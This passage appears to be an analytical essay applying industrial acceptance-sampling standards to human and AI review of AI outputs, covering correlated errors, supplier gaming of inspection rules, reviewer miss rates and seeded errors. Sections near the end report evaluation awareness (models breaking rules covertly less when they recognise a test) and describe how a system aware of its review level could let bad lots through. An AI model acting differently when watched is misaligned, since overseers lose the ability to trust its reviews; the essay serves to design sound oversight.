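The last row differs from the factory rule. During a pause, a factory's machines may cool down or its skilled staff may leave, but an AI system that nobody has altered will work the same way afterwards. The customer still has to check that the requests haven't changed in the meantime.

Technical changes, such as a move to faster servers, should at least prompt a set of test runs, even when they are not supposed to affect the answers. Anthropic's faults are a good reason not to exempt them.

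A system that loses reduced review after a change should go back to normal review. Tightened review would be too harsh, since the new version may well be better than the old one. But a system already on tightened review should stay there, because otherwise a supplier could escape it by rewording a prompt. MIL-STD-105E similarly requires tightened inspection when inspection resumes after a discontinuation.

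Frequent changes to an AI system prevent most of the reduction in sample size. A system needs at least ten lots to qualify for reduced inspection. If it changes every 15 lots, at most five of them can have samples of 50 instead of 125, and the average sample is at least 100. If it changes every 50 lots, the average can fall to 65. A company that adjusts its prompt every week and forms one lot a week will never qualify, however good its outputs are. It could save up its changes and make them together, or test a small change to show that it has done no harm.

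### Outputs that fail together

The probabilities behind the sampling plans also assume that items fail independently, but AI outputs often don't. If a model misreads a contract at the start of a conversation, every later answer about the contract may be wrong. In Camargo's example, a model writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment program. The model may have written that line by chance, but the program then fails every time it reaches it.

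Suppose a reviewer picks 25 conversations and checks five outputs in each, 125 in all. Within a conversation, the correlation between one output being defective and another being defective is 0.5. For clusters of *m* items with correlation *ρ*, the *effective sample size* is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The denominator is the factor by which shared errors increase the variance of the number of defective items. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 125 outputs provide about as much information on the defect rate as 42 independent ones.

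The effect on acceptance depends on how the errors are shared. In the simple model below, half of the conversations have five outputs that are all good or all defective, and the other half have five independent outputs. This gives a correlation of 0.5. The customer uses the normal plan and accepts up to three defective outputs. The table gives exact probabilities, which can differ by about 0.01 from the earlier Poisson figures.

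| True defect rate | Accepted if outputs are independent | Accepted with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 2% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 3% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Shared errors make both kinds of mistake more common. The customer rejects three times as many lots from a system at the 1% limit, because one bad conversation is enough to fail the lot. At a 5% defect rate, the customer accepts more than twice as many lots, because the defective outputs are concentrated in fewer conversations, which the sample is more likely to miss.

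Better sampling solves most of this problem. A lot of 2,000 outputs, with five from each conversation, contains 400 conversations. If the reviewer picks 125 outputs individually at random, few of them come from the same conversation, and the effective sample size is about 111. Taking one output from each of 125 conversations avoids the loss altogether, but it takes longer if the reviewer has to read each conversation from the beginning.

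Published accuracy figures need the same caution. Megahed and colleagues tested the recall application by having two models each process the same 30 notices. Reviewers gave 720 ratings, but these covered only 60 extractions. Several reviewers' ratings of the same extraction are not separate evidence of how often a model makes mistakes.

Some errors affect outputs throughout a lot, for instance when a prompt contains last year's tax rate. These errors make sampling more useful because they violate the assumption behind Mood's theorem. Defective outputs in the sample are then a sign that the rest of the lot contains more, so the customer has a good reason to reject it.

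Errors can also affect several suppliers at once. A customer who buys from three companies that use the same model may keep a separate record for each, but a fault in the model can spoil the outputs of all three in the same week. Moving work between them would not help.

### Freezing, repeating and recording

In some ways an AI system can be steadier than a factory, because a stored model does not change with use, whereas a machine tool wears a little with every part it makes. Customers who run a model on their own computers can keep the same version for as long as they like. Megahed and colleagues tested one such model, a small one with openly available weights that runs without specialised graphics hardware. Those who use a model through its developer's servers can keep a version only while the developer offers it.

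A customer can also send the same request to a model hundreds of times, whereas a factory can't make the same item again under identical conditions. Garcia-Lorite and Merino started each run with no earlier context and treated the runs as independent. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify this independence for a closed model.

Suppose a customer keeps 500 past requests with known correct answers and tests each new version of the AI system on them before using it. If the defect rate is still 1%, the test produces five defective answers on average, and ten or more only about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 3%, it produces ten or more about 93% of the time. The customer can detect most such increases before any lot goes out, which a factory's customer can rarely do. This works only if the saved requests still resemble the current work and errors in the answers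 are largely independent.

If the company logs the time, model version, prompt and tools for each output, and later discovers a fault that a test missed, it can find the outputs that the fault may have affected and review them again. It can also use the logs to divide past outputs into lots, separating those made before a change from those made after it.

If a company freezes the model, prompt and tools, and the requests stay the same, the system is close to the constant process in Mood's theorem. Its past outputs give a good estimate of the defect rate, and the sample from each new lot adds little to that estimate. If a review costs $2 and a missed defect costs $100, the break-even defect rate is 2%. If the rate is known to be 1%, the company only needs to review enough outputs to detect a change, but at a known 3%, reviewing every output is cheaper.

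## Suppliers who respond to inspection

A supplier partly chooses its defect rate by deciding how much to spend on materials, maintenance and staff, and it makes that choice knowing that the customer will inspect the result. The calculations so far leave out this choice and treat the defect rate as a property of the process.

ISO gives its sampling scheme, ISO 2859, two purposes: first to put pressure on the supplier, and second to limit the customer's risk from an occasional poor lot. A common reading of acceptance sampling leaves out the first, and assumes that the inspector sorts good lots from bad while the supplier carries on as before. In *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, Hryniewicz (2011) notes that statisticians have called the method "passive", in contrast to "active" methods that monitor a process while it runs. He finds both labels misleading, and explains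 that criticism of the older plans led statisticians to build more active features into schemes such as ISO 2859.

### How rejections pay for better quality

A supplier who wants to keep costs down will weigh the cost of better production against the cost of rejected lots. I. D. Hill analysed this incentive in a 1960 paper, *The Economic Incentive Provided by Sampling Inspection*, and S. Andrew Starbird later modelled suppliers who choose the quality level with the lowest expected cost.

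Suppose each rejected lot in the running example costs the supplier $1,000, because someone has to sort 2,000 items at 50 cents each. The table gives the average cost of rejections per lot delivered, ignoring the stopping rule and reduced inspection.

| True defect rate | Normal plan alone | With tightened inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $4 | $4 |
| 1% | $38 | $42 |
| 1.5% | $121 | $180 |
| 2% | $242 | $416 |
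| 3% | $516 | $722 |

Lowering the defect rate from 2% to 1% saves the supplier about $200 per lot under the normal plan alone, and about $370 if the customer also uses tightened inspection. An improvement that costs $300 per lot is therefore worthwhile only if the customer applies the switching rules. The 1963 stopping rule gives the supplier a further reason to improve. If each stop costs the supplier $10,000, the rule adds about $430 per lot to the supplier's costs at a 2% defect rate and about $8 at 1%.

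The pressure on suppliers to improve is weak at both ends of the range. A supplier already at the 1% limit saves only $38 per lot by improving to 0.5%. Reduced inspection is meant to provide a further incentive, but the savings go to whoever pays for inspection. By Brown and Rutemiller's figures, a supplier at 0.5% has 49 fewer items inspected per lot than a supplier at 1%. At 50 cents per item, that saves about $25 per lot, but the supplier gets none of it if the customer pays the inspectors.

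At the other end, a supplier who improves from 5% to 4% reduces rejections only from 95% of lots to about 88%, and saves about $70 per lot. Such a supplier has to improve a great deal before rejections fall much. All these figures depend on the assumed $1,000 cost of a rejected lot. If the supplier can sell rejected lots to someone else for almost the same price, a rejection costs little and the supplier has little reason to improve.

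### Good items first, bad items later

A supplier can also respond by studying the rules and delivering poor quality when the customer is least likely to notice. Dodge's plan for production lines, CSP-1, is the simplest case. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are good, then checks each later item with probability *f*, and returns to full inspection after finding a defective one. Suppose the supplier can tell which kind of inspection is in force:

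1. The supplier sends *i* good items. The inspector checks them all and changes to sampling.
2. The supplier now sends only defective items. The inspector finds one after an average of 1/*f* items, by which time 1/*f* − 1 others have gone through.
3. Full inspection resumes, and the supplier goes back to sending good items.

A cycle contains *i* + 1/*f* items on average, so the share of output that is defective and undetected is

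(1/f − 1) / (i + 1/f)

With *i* = 100 and *f* = 1/10, this is 9/110, or 8.2%. When the defect rate is constant, the undetected share never exceeds about 1.1%.

No other strategy does better against this plan. During sampling, the inspector misses an average of nine defective items for each one found, whatever order they arrive in. Each one found brings back full inspection, which catches every defective item and ends only after 100 good ones. The supplier must therefore send, on average, at least 110 items to get nine defective ones through. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that CSP-1 guarantees a limit on outgoing defects even when the process is not in statistical control, although this limit differs from the one Dodge calculated.

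White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class*, found such limits for many related plans by treating the process as an opponent, called Nature, who chooses when to submit defective items. Hryniewicz describes this opponent as an omniscient "evil demon" and reports that critics find the conditions hardly realistic. But the supplier in the example only needs to see whether the inspector is checking every item.

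Hillier proposed a milder case in 1964, in which a process runs at an acceptable level and then suddenly deteriorates. By his formula, such a breakdown lets through at most about eight more defective items than the 1.1% limit would allow. The hostile supplier does similar damage in every 110-item cycle.

The limit of 8.2% holds only if the supplier cannot predict which items the inspector will check. If the inspector checks every tenth item, the supplier can keep sending nine bad items followed by one good one, so 90% of the output is defective and undetected. Picking one item at random from each group of ten is safer, but the supplier can still exploit it if they see each pick as it happens. They can send good items until the inspector has chosen, then bad ones for the rest of the group, so that on average 45% of the output is defective and undetected.

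A longer qualifying run also lowers the limit, but it requires more inspection. To bring the worst case down to 1.1% while still checking one item in ten, the inspector would have to require about 810 good items in a row instead of 100. For an honest supplier with a constant defect rate of 0.1%, the share of items inspected would rise from 11% to 20%. At a 1% defect rate, it would rise from 23% to almost 100%.

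### Exploiting the rules for lots

The same formula applies to skipping whole lots. If the customer inspects two lots in five after ten acceptances in a row, a supplier can deliver ten good lots and then only bad ones until one fails inspection. On average, 1.5 bad lots get through for every 12.5 delivered, or 12%, and these lots can be as bad as the supplier likes.

Reduced inspection is harder to exploit because the customer still samples every lot. Suppose a supplier makes 0.5% defective items under normal inspection and lets the rate rise to 3% whenever reduced inspection begins. Under the American rules, the supplier stays on reduced inspection for only 2.3 lots on average and then needs at least ten lots to qualify for it again. The average defect rate over the cycle is just below 1%.

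A supplier could also avoid tightened inspection by spacing out its bad lots, since a rejection counts toward tightening only for the next four lots. If every fifth lot has 3% defective items and the others 0.5%, the bad lots are always too far apart for their rejections to trigger it. Inspection is tightened only when a good lot is rejected within four lots of a rejected bad one, which happens about once in 420 lots. But the supplier gains little, because the customer accepts 48% of the bad lots, compared with 44% when the same number arrive at random.

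### A plan that limits the damage

In 1945 Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz pointed out that Dodge's limit can fail when quality varies, and proposed a plan whose limit holds whatever the supplier does. The inspector divides production into large groups, and each group into *n* segments of 1/*f* items, then checks one randomly chosen item from each segment. After finding *c* + 1 defective items, the inspector checks every item in the group's remaining segments, and returns to sampling for the next group.

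Take groups of 2,500 items, divided into 250 segments of ten, with *c* = 2. The inspector misses an average of nine defective items for each one found and finds at most three before full inspection starts. On average, at most 27 defective items per group can therefore go through undetected during sampling. As a share of all items, the limit is

(c + 1)(1 − f) / n

which is 3 × 0.9/250, or 1.08%. The table compares this plan with CSP-1 at *i* = 100 and *f* = 1/10.

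| | CSP-1 | Wald and Wolfowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Share inspected at a constant 0.1% | 11% | 10% |
| Share inspected at a constant 1% | 23% | 25% |
| Share inspected at a constant 3% | 70% | 64% |
| Highest undetected share at a constant rate | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Highest undetected share whatever the supplier does | 8.2% | 1.1% |

For about the same amount of work as CSP-1, Wald and Wolfowitz's plan gives the inspector much better protection against a hostile supplier. It does worse when a process breaks down completely. If every item is defective, CSP-1 stays on full inspection and nothing gets through, while Wald and Wolfowitz's plan lets 27 defective items through in every group because the defect count restarts with each one. Read and Beattie removed this weakness in 1961 by having the inspector sort the segments already sampled and then start a new group, but according to Hryniewicz, nobody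 knows how their version performs when quality varies.

The original plan resists manipulation because a supplier cannot build up a good record and then exploit it. For the same reason, it lacks the long-term pressure of the switching rules. A supplier who did badly in one group faces no stricter treatment in the next.

### Heavier inspection as a penalty

Economists have studied how a record can influence behaviour when the law limits fines. In models by Greenberg (1984) and Harrington (1988), the regulator moves firms between groups according to their record. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's version with these rules:

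- In the light group, the regulator inspects a firm with a probability of 20% per period. A firm caught breaking the rules pays $50 and moves to the heavy group.
- In the heavy group, the probability is 50% and the fine is $300. A firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the light group.

Suppose compliance costs a firm $200 per period. The expected fine for breaking the rules is $10 in the light group and $150 in the heavy group, so a firm that considers only the present period never complies.

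A firm that looks ahead may behave differently. Suppose it breaks the rules in the light group and complies in the heavy group, and values each dollar in the next period at 90 cents. Let *L* and *H* be its expected total costs, starting from the light and the heavy group. Then

L = 10 + 0.9 × (0.2H + 0.8L)

H = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45L + 0.55H)

The 0.45 is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance of a return. The solution is *L* = $599 and *H* = $877.

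| Policy | Cost starting in the light group | Cost starting in the heavy group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Never comply | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Comply only in the heavy group | $599 | $877 |

In the heavy group, complying costs $50 more than the expected fine. But complying also brings a 45% chance of returning to the light group, where future costs are $277 lower. That chance is worth about $112 today. Economists call this *leverage*, because the regulator gets compliance that the fines alone would not produce.

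Such a firm spends about 31% of its time in the heavy group and complies only then. The regulator inspects it in 29% of periods on average. If the regulator inspected every firm at that rate, with the $300 fine, the expected fine would be about $88 and no firm would comply. Leverage therefore improves compliance, but the firms with the best current standing are the ones breaking the rules.

The result also depends on a realistic chance of returning after a passed inspection. If that chance is 10% instead of 90%, never complying becomes the cheapest policy in both groups. Under tightened inspection, the incentive to improve likewise depends on the chance of return. A supplier who can reach a 0.5% defect rate has an 88% chance of passing the next five lots, and so has a good reason to try. One who can only improve from 3% to 2% has a chance of about 5%, and may give up.

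Cason and Gangadharan put these choices to 114 students playing for money. In theory, nobody should comply in the light group and everybody should in the heavy group. In the case worked out above, the students complied 11% of the time under light inspection and 63% under heavy inspection, a difference in the predicted direction but smaller than the model implies. The evidence Cason and Gangadharan cite from real firms also varies in strength. American paper mills caught breaking environmental rules faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters, as in the model. At Canadian petroleum storage sites, inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

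Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, raises a different objection to Harrington's argument. It assumes that firms are identical and their compliance costs are known, and Raymond shows that the results may not hold without those assumptions. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers another explanation, that firms comply under small fines because the regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. A customer makes a similar bargain by overlooking late paperwork so that the supplier will take more care over safety faults.

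Greenberg added a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. According to Cason and Gangadharan, this can reduce violations dramatically, but only if inspectors never mistake a compliant firm for an offender. Otherwise, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every period. Such mistakes are regular in acceptance sampling, because a compliant supplier's lots are sometimes rejected by chance. If discontinuation were permanent, a supplier exactly at the AQL would be shut out after about 1,300 lots on average under the 1963 rules. The later standards avoid this by letting sampling resume after the supplier has corrected the process.

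### Pollution on days without monitoring

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found a large natural example of suppliers responding to an inspection schedule. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. Many monitoring sites measure them only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. Monitoring a site every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring.

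Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle pollution on days with and without monitoring. Around sites monitored every six days, pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap disappeared when a monitor was retired, and there was no gap around sites monitored daily. Few other causes of pollution follow a six-day cycle, so these comparisons are good evidence that people were responding to the schedule.

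The average gap of 1.6% is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the limit, and was almost zero when its air had been good. The measurements were therefore most misleading when they were most likely to affect the county's legal status. In acceptance sampling, a supplier close to losing reduced inspection has a similar reason to take special care over the lots the customer will inspect.

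The penalties fall on whole counties, and local governments seem to have helped coordinate the response. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to cut pollution on monitored days. Pollution fell on those days without shifting to the days between them, so the warnings may have done some good, but they also made the air look cleaner than it usually was.

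The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of random dates. If the dates had been random and unannounced, nobody could have timed pollution cuts to the monitored days. Zou instead recommends continuous monitoring, which also eliminates unmonitored days.

Random sampling does not help if the supplier controls the measuring equipment. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for signs that their operators had shut them down strategically, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A customer who samples from a supplier's records faces the same risk. If the inspector replaces a missing record with another, the supplier can hide a defective item by losing its record. The inspector can remove that advantage by counting missing records as defective.

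### Who pays for a rejected lot of AI outputs

A factory's owner pays for rejected lots and can also improve the process. With AI outputs, the party that pays for rejections may not be the one that can improve the process.

| | Cost of a rejected lot | What can change as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Company that deploys the model | Corrections, delays and lost payments | The prompt, the tools, the company's own checks and the choice of model |
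| Developer of the model | Usually none, unless the company complains or leaves | Later versions of the model |
| The model | None | Nothing, unless someone retrains it or adds the result to its instructions |

The standards therefore put economic pressure mainly on the deploying company, which is the supplier in this comparison. It can respond much as a factory does, and the $1,000 calculation above applies to it directly. Like a factory, it can also exploit the rules. Once a customer has moved to reduced review, the company could switch to a cheaper model and keep the savings until the reviewers notice, even if neither model is sophisticated.

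The developer feels the pressure only indirectly, and feels it less if the company is one of thousands of customers. Contracts can pass some of the cost on to the developer, for instance by giving the company a refund when a model update causes rejections.

Rejecting an output does not change the model. If the developer uses the reviewers' decisions to train a later version, the training will favour whatever the reviewers accepted. The later version may produce better outputs, or outputs whose faults reviewers miss.

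### Tests that a model can recognise

Training can make a model produce different outputs when its input looks like a test, even if the model has nothing to gain. Researchers call a model's recognition of tests *evaluation awareness*.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published experiments on covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's models. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned that they might be undergoing a test. The researchers found evidence that recognising a test made the models less likely to break rules covertly, and that not recognising one made them more likely to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model the same month, also described a model that often remarked on being tested.

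These experiments used artificial situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. They don't show that a model summarises invoices more carefully when it recognises a test. A model's written remarks are also an imperfect measure, since it may respond to a cue without mentioning it.

The findings weaken the evidence from prepared tests. A customer who runs each new version on 500 saved requests with known answers can detect most ordinary faults, but those requests may be recognisable as a test. If they are, a good result may not carry over to real work.

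### Choosing outputs after they exist

Reviewers can largely avoid this problem by sampling at random from finished outputs made for real users. The model produces each output before the reviewer chooses the sample, so the output cannot depend on whether it will be reviewed. The sample therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the lot's defect rate, provided the reviewers can recognise the defects. Factories use the same safeguard when the supplier has to offer a complete lot before the customer picks the sample.

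Random choice within a lot hides which outputs the customer will review, but not how many. A prompt may state that a person will check every answer, or the system may be able to read project notes that record a change to reduced review. The system's outputs could then differ between review levels, as in Harrington's model, although each sample would still be accurate for its own lot. In that case, taking a small sample from every lot is a safer way to reduce review than skipping lots, because a system that could tell when the customer was skipping lots could get entire bad lots through.

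The customer can reduce this risk by keeping the prompt and the surrounding files identical at all review levels. Staff at the deploying company will often know the level anyway, so it also helps to check for a gap directly, as Zou did with satellite data. The customer can review an extra random sample from periods of light review and compare its defect rate with that of a sample from periods of normal review. With 1,000 outputs in each sample, defect rates of 1% and 3% would produce about 10 and 30 defective outputs, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. If the rates were 1% and 1.5%, the counts would be about 10 and 15, which could easily be chance. Detecting a modest gap would take much larger samples, and Zou needed 13 years of data to measure one of 1.6%.

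Random review also offers little protection if a single bad output can do the damage. Suppose a lot of 2,000 outputs contains exactly one that would leak a customer's data. The chance that a sample includes it is the sample size divided by the lot size, so a normal sample of 125 has a 6% chance and a reduced sample of 50 has a 2.5% chance. For a 95% chance, the customer would have to review 1,900 outputs. If every lot contained one such output, normal review would miss an average of 15 before finding the first.

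Finding a defective item helps only if the customer holds the lot back until the review is complete. Many AI systems now act directly, for example by sending payments or deleting files. By the time a reviewer picks such an action from the log, it has already taken effect.

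## Missed defects and defects of unequal gravity

A supplier qualifies for lighter inspection based on its record, which contains only the defects that inspectors noticed. The calculations so far assume that inspectors notice every defect and never flag a good item. They also treat all defects alike, so three spelling mistakes in a sample count the same as three leaked passwords.

### The defect rate that inspectors see

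Let *m* be the *miss rate*, the share of defective items that inspectors pass, and *a* the *false alarm rate*, the share of good items that they flag. If the true defect rate is *p*, the share of items they flag is the *apparent defect rate*:

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the supplier in the running example makes 3% defective items, and the inspectors miss 60% of them but never flag a good one. The apparent defect rate is 0.03 × 0.4, or 1.2%. In a sample of 125, the inspectors find an average of 1.5 defective items instead of the 3.75 it contains on average. Normal inspection, which allows three defective items per sample, accepts 93% of lots instead of 48%.

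| True defect rate | Accepted with accurate inspectors | Accepted if they miss 60% | Accepted if they miss 60% and flag 1% of good items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 3% | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

With both kinds of error, the customer rejects more lots from the supplier at the 1% limit and accepts more from the bad suppliers, so the plan is worse at telling them apart. Statisticians have long known about this flattening of the curve, according to *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025). Standard plans traditionally assume a single inspector who makes no mistakes, but ISO's 2025 draft includes a clause on inspection errors.

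### How misses earn lighter inspection

Each overlooked defect improves the supplier's record, so misses also affect how later lots are inspected. With accurate inspectors, a supplier at a 2% defect rate has less than one chance in 40,000 of earning reduced inspection in its first ten lots under the American rules. If the inspectors miss 60% of defects, the chance is 22%. Under the ISO switching score, the same miss rate raises the chance from 0.2% to 43%.

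Missed defects also slow the customer's reaction when quality declines. If the defect rate jumps to 3% while the supplier is on normal inspection, the switch to tightened inspection takes 79 lots on average, compared with four if no defects are missed. After the same jump, a supplier on reduced inspection would stay on it for about eight lots instead of 2.3.

A customer who knows the miss rate can compensate with a larger sample. Dividing 125 by 0.4 gives about 313 items, and with the same acceptance number of 3 this restores the original curve. This works only if the miss rate stays the same, and inspectors examining two and a half times as many items may start to miss more. The customer can't tell from the record alone whether the miss rate has changed, because a fall in the apparent defect rate from 3% to 1.2% could mean a better supplier or more careless inspectors.

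### Several inspectors for the same items

Maisano and colleagues calculated what happens when five inspectors check the same items separately. They invented the error rates, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real inspectors. In the middle scenario of three, individual inspectors miss between 5.5% and 44.5% of defective items and flag between 6% and 30% of good ones.

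If the majority decides, these rates imply that the group misses about 7% of defective items and flags about 4% of good ones. If an item passes only when all five inspectors pass it, the group misses almost no defective items but flags about 66% of good ones. Maisano and colleagues therefore favour majority voting unless the inspectors make very few errors.

Majority voting works badly, however, when each inspector misses most defects. Three inspectors who each miss 60% would together miss 65% by majority vote, because at least two of them would usually overlook the defect. Flagging an item whenever at least one inspector objects would cut the misses to 22% but cause more false alarms. All these figures assume that the inspectors' errors are independent. Maisano and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if several inspectors tend to misjudge the same type of flaw.

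### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, for tasks such as finding a knife in luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

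Experts are affected too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that participants in a breast screening study missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches to study much rarer targets. Players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of the types that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

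This effect can make a good supplier look even better. Suppose a supplier improves from 3% to 1% defective, and the inspectors' miss rate rises from 30% to 60% as defects become rarer. The apparent defect rate falls from 2.1% to 0.4%, which is about fivefold, while the true rate has fallen threefold. If quality later declines, inspectors may find a larger share of the defects again, but by then the supplier may be on reduced inspection.

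Researchers disagree about the cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, reports that most earlier work points to a change in the decision threshold, meaning that people still see the targets as well as before but demand more evidence before reporting one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention.

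The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, but only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts also increased false alarms. Feedback alone can strengthen the effect, because people who learn after each decision that there was nothing to find come to expect nothing. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks instead start to count borderline cases as targets. Reviewers who rarely see a serious error might likewise start to flag trivial ones.

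These experiments mostly involve looking for objects or shapes in pictures. Checking a legal summary takes longer and requires other skills, so the percentages don't transfer directly to AI outputs.

### How people review AI outputs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect decades of research on automation to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. They describe *approval fatigue*, in which users who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention to them. An agent also produces plans, reasoning and results faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

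Reviewers cope by taking shortcuts. In the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite, users treated a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewers who rely on these shortcuts will mostly catch obvious errors and miss well-written ones.

Long use of automation can also weaken the skills reviewers need. A person who only approves an agent's code gets less practice writing code and may then find it harder to spot faults. Reduced review could add to this problem, because reviewers of a reliable system read fewer outputs and see fewer errors to learn from.

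Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and ran no experiment of their own, and some of their evidence is self-reported by users. They give good reasons to expect misses, but a customer who needs a miss rate for the formula has to measure it.

### Measuring misses with seeded errors

The customer can plant outputs with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers find. Airports do something similar with *threat image projection* software, which adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it then learn that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

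Suppose reviewers find 16 of 40 planted errors. The estimated miss rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 75%. If the same reviewers found defects in 1.2% of the real outputs, and a second check confirmed all of them, the true defect rate is about 3% (1.2% divided by 0.4). Given the interval for the miss rate, it could be anywhere from 2.2% to 4.8%. With 200 planted errors and the same miss rate, the range narrows to between 2.6% and 3.6%. Neither range allows for chance in the 1.2%.

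Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can improve reviewers' performance. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among L-shaped figures, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Fifty students also did a version with 50 extra trials scattered among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra trial contained a T and ended with feedback. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials than they did without the extra trials, and false alarms did not increase noticeably. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not just from the feedback.

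A miss rate measured this way therefore applies only to review that includes planted errors. A customer who plants errors only during an annual audit will probably underestimate the misses during the rest of the year.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had participants search for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. By analogy, planting wrong dates may do little to help reviewers notice invented court cases. Planted errors may not outperform a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

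The customer has to leave planted errors out of the lot's defect count and remove them before releasing the lot. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, would credit human oversight only after a test with planted errors at a realistic workload. The test would also measure how often reviewers intervene wrongly and how quickly they escalate a problem. Nobody has yet validated the framework in practice.

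### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can read every output, but it may overlook the same errors as the model that made them. Suppose a human reviewer misses 60% of defects, an AI reviewer misses 40%, and the customer counts an output as defective if either flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss 24% of defects. If their errors overlap as much as possible, they miss 40%, and the human adds nothing to the AI reviewer's findings. In general, for miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share that both miss lies between

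max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) and min(m₁, m₂)

Srivastava recommends using these limits unless tests have shown that two controls fail independently. At a true defect rate of 3%, normal review would then accept between 48% and 81% of lots, or 68% if the errors are independent. The human reviewer alone would accept 93%.

Asking several AI reviewers doesn't help much if they share a bias. Suppose a customer thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. Each reviewer passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so each independent pass triples the odds that the answer is correct. After five independent passes, the customer should be 99.7% sure. But if a misleading document causes the reviewers to pass 90% of wrong answers too, the five passes provide no evidence and the chance is still 60%.

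Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove more generally that a method that treats biased checks as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer. They also tested AI checkers on 40 factual claims, giving the checkers a shared background account that could be misleading. In one case the account gave the publication date of *The Hobbit* as 22 September 1937, one day late, and two models accepted it. A third model, which had not seen the account and looked up the evidence itself, corrected the date.

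Their method, which allows for shared bias, made no errors on the 40 claims, while a version that treated the checks as independent made one. A difference of one error could easily be due to chance. The proof is stronger evidence than the test, and it suggests that a customer should pay for a checker with a different source of information before buying more checks of the same kind.

Seeded errors may not reveal shared blind spots, because whoever plants an error already knows about it. A better test set would include real errors that earlier reviews missed and users later reported.

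### Classes of defect and separate limits

The standards account for gravity by dividing defects into classes. ISO's draft puts the defects of highest concern in class A, which gets a very small AQL. Class B gets a larger AQL, and any further classes get larger ones still. The customer can use the same sample for all classes but counts the defects in each class separately.

In the running example, suppose the customer keeps the AQL of 1% for ordinary defects and sets one of 0.1% for serious ones. For the serious class, the American tables again give a sample of 125, but with an acceptance number of 0. If 1% of a supplier's items have serious defects, the customer accepts only 29% of the supplier's lots, compared with 96% if all defects counted alike under the 1% limit.

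ISO warns that extra classes of defect affect the overall chance of acceptance. A supplier exactly at both limits passes the ordinary test 96% of the time and the serious one 88%. If the two kinds of defect occur independently, the supplier passes both tests about 85% of the time.

For *critical defects*, such as those that make a product dangerous to use, the standards do more than set a smaller AQL. Under MIL-STD-105D, the responsible authority may require the supplier to check every item for them, and the customer may reject a lot as soon as one appears. ISO's draft also has a special reservation for critical classes and leaves decisions about it to the responsible authority.

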